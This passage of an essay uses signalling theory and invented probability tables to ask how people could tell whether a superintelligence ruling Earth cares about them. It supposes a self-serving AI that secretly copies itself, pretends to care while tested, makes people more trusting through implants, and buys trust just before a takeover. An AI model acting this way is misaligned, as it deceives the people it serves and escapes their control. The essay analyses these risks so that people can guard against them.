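Fearon also described a solution, in which the rising side gives away some of the sources of its new strength. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could still use them remotely, but it would lose them if it broke its word. A steward could similarly depend on computers that people could destroy. However, it might secretly copy itself elsewhere, and people would have to prove that no such copy existed. It might also become so rich that it could do without those computers. Credible commitment is also "dual-use", as *Multi-Agent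 Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns. An AI that could bind itself to help people could also bind itself to cut off the electricity of any city that disobeyed it.

Even a sincere AI's aims might change. Patell and Guest note that a government's aims can shift when new people take office or when power corrupts its leaders. An AI could change its aims by redesigning itself, or it could build a successor with different ones. People who already had their own power plants and factories would have some protection against this that a sincere promise wouldn't give them.

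### What the evidence might be worth

Suppose one of 200 superintelligences, half of them caring and half self-serving, is in charge of Earth. Before it acts, the chance that it cares is 50 percent. The figures below are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate them, but they show how much depends on what a self-serving AI would do.

| What people see | Caring AIs that do this | Self-serving AIs that do this | Chance that this one cares |
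|---|---|---|---|
| An offer it can withdraw | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| A transfer of power it can't reverse | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | About 95% |
| No offer | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | About 13% |
| No offer, if half of caring AIs wait for safety | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | About 42% |

In the first row, 120 of the AIs make an offer, and 90 of those (75 percent) care about humans. An irreversible transfer is better evidence of caring only because fewer self-serving AIs would make one.

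A caring AI might also hold back an offer for safety, so silence is weaker evidence against an AI than the third row suggests. If half of caring AIs held back, silence would lower the chance that an AI cares only from 50 percent to about 42 percent. An offer would also be less reassuring, because only 50 caring AIs would make one, along with 30 self-serving ones. The chance that an AI making an offer cares would fall from 75 percent to about 63 percent.

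Caution weakens the evidence from an irreversible transfer much less. If only 40 of the caring AIs would risk one, and still only 5 of the self-serving ones would, the chance that an AI making the transfer cares would be 40 out of 45, or about 89 percent. If people saw no transfer, the chance would be 60 out of 155, or about 39 percent. People would therefore learn much more from a transfer than from its absence.

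The result also depends on how likely one initially thinks it is that a superintelligence would care. Someone who starts at 10 percent should move to 25 percent after a revocable offer and to about 67 percent after an irreversible transfer. If the AI makes the offer first and the transfer later, she shouldn't count them as separate pieces of evidence, because nearly every AI that makes the transfer will also have made the offer.

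People would probably disagree about what the offer showed. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested costly signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a country seem more resolved, but how credible the politicians found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Similarly, someone who already liked the steward might find its offer convincing, while someone who didn't might call it a trick.

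Researchers could get slightly better figures by training some weaker AIs to be self-serving and others to care about people, then putting them in simulated worlds where they could share power. This would at least show which offers a self-serving AI thinks of making. But a weak AI has never had the chance to rule the world, so its behavior might not show what a strong one would do.

### How a self-serving AI could make a generous offer

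The simplest way for an uncaring superintelligence to seem caring is to offer something it can provide with little effort. Healthy gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, which uses energy. But *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses the idea that this energy is already "budgeted for", because a gazelle needs speed and agility to escape anyway. A superintelligence that had already studied brains for its own purposes might likewise be able to design a memory implant in an afternoon, giving people something precious with almost no extra effort. If it could also switch the implants off remotely, it wouldn't have given up any power.

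People do seem to discount low-cost signals. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) tested how people judge signals between countries and found that, for most kinds of signal, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. The exception was a cost that the sender could recover by doing what it said it would. But the subjects knew what the signals cost. People might badly overestimate what an implant cost an AI to develop, because human scientists would have needed a century to develop it.

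A self-serving AI might also want more capable helpers. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares such an AI to a dictator who expects to stay in power. If he steals everything, his subjects stop producing much. Suppose an AI can steal 10 units this year and 2 in each later year, or tax people 5 units every year. By the third year, it has 14 units from stealing or 15 from taxing, and the difference keeps growing. A patient AI would choose to tax, and Thompson argues that it might even nurture people because they were useful to it. It might also make binding commitments, such as permanently fixing its tax rate, so that people would produce more. Even a binding commitment therefore doesn't prove that an AI cares about people.

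Thompson's argument works only while people can produce something that the AI can't get more easily without them. An offer of enhancement is therefore more suspicious early on, when human workers are still useful, than it would be once machines could do everything. The details of the offer would also help people judge the AI's motives. An AI that wanted better workers might make people better engineers but no better at finding flaws in its plans. A caring AI would have no reason to withhold that ability, except perhaps for safety.

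Implants are also suspicious because the AI designs them. It could make the people who accepted them a little more trusting, or a little less interested in politics. A self-serving AI would then gain by giving implants away, and the offer would be easier for it to make than for a caring AI, as if studying were easier for Spence's less productive applicants. If 80 of the 100 self-serving AIs would offer such implants, but only 60 of the 100 caring ones would because the rest were being careful, an offer would lower the chance that the AI cares from 50 percent to about 43.

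If people with the implants said they now liked the AI more, that wouldn't settle whether its motives were good, since the implants might have caused the change. A randomized trial could help. Doctors could choose at random which volunteers got their implants first, then test everyone on finding flaws hidden in the AI's plans. It would be a bad sign if the volunteers with implants got better at every kind of puzzle except finding the AI's mistakes. It would be safer still if human engineers could understand the implants' design and build them in their own factories.

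### An AI that has no reason to pretend

A self-serving AI has reason to use any of these tricks only if it has something to gain from people's trust. If nothing people did could help or hinder it, it would probably ignore them or use their land for something else. A caring AI would still want to help, so an offer from an AI with nothing to gain would be good evidence of care even if the offer required no sacrifice. In Spence's terms, it is as if a degree no longer earned any wage and only people who enjoy studying still pursued one. If only 2 of the 100 self-serving AIs would make an offer, compared with 90 of the caring ones, an AI that makes one has about a 98 percent chance of being caring.

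This reasoning has some gaps. An AI that suspected its developers were testing it in a simulation might pretend to care until it was sure they weren't. Or it might find pleasing people slightly easier than policing them. People would also have to know that the AI didn't need their trust. A self-serving AI that did need it would benefit from hiding that need, because its offers would then look sincere.

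The most dangerous time would probably be just before an AI became strong enough to do without people. A self-serving AI would then have the most to gain from their trust, since it would be close to taking over, and it would be willing to give up a great deal to win it. Later, its offers would be better evidence of its motives, but people might no longer be able to act on what they learned, except by refusing the implants if the AI let them.

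### Offers, deliveries and transfers of power

An offer of enhancement is the weakest evidence of an AI's motives, because the AI can make one and then keep finding reasons to put off the first operation. If a patient's memory improves and doctors independent of the AI confirm that she is well, the AI has done at least part of what it promised, which rules out that it never meant to help. But an AI that wanted cleverer workers or wanted to shape people's opinions would also carry out the enhancement.

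Transferred power is better evidence than either, provided that people can use it without the AI's permission. To test this, they might run their own power plants and chip factories for a year with the AI shut out, and overrule it on something it clearly wanted. A self-serving AI would find this much harder to accept than handing out implants. Even if people had misjudged the AI, the transfer would leave them better able to resist it.

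An AI's motives would also be harder to judge if it enhanced people before giving them power, because it might only be giving power to people it had already changed to suit itself. It would be more convincing if the AI first gave power to people without implants, including some who disliked it and had said they would never accept an implant.
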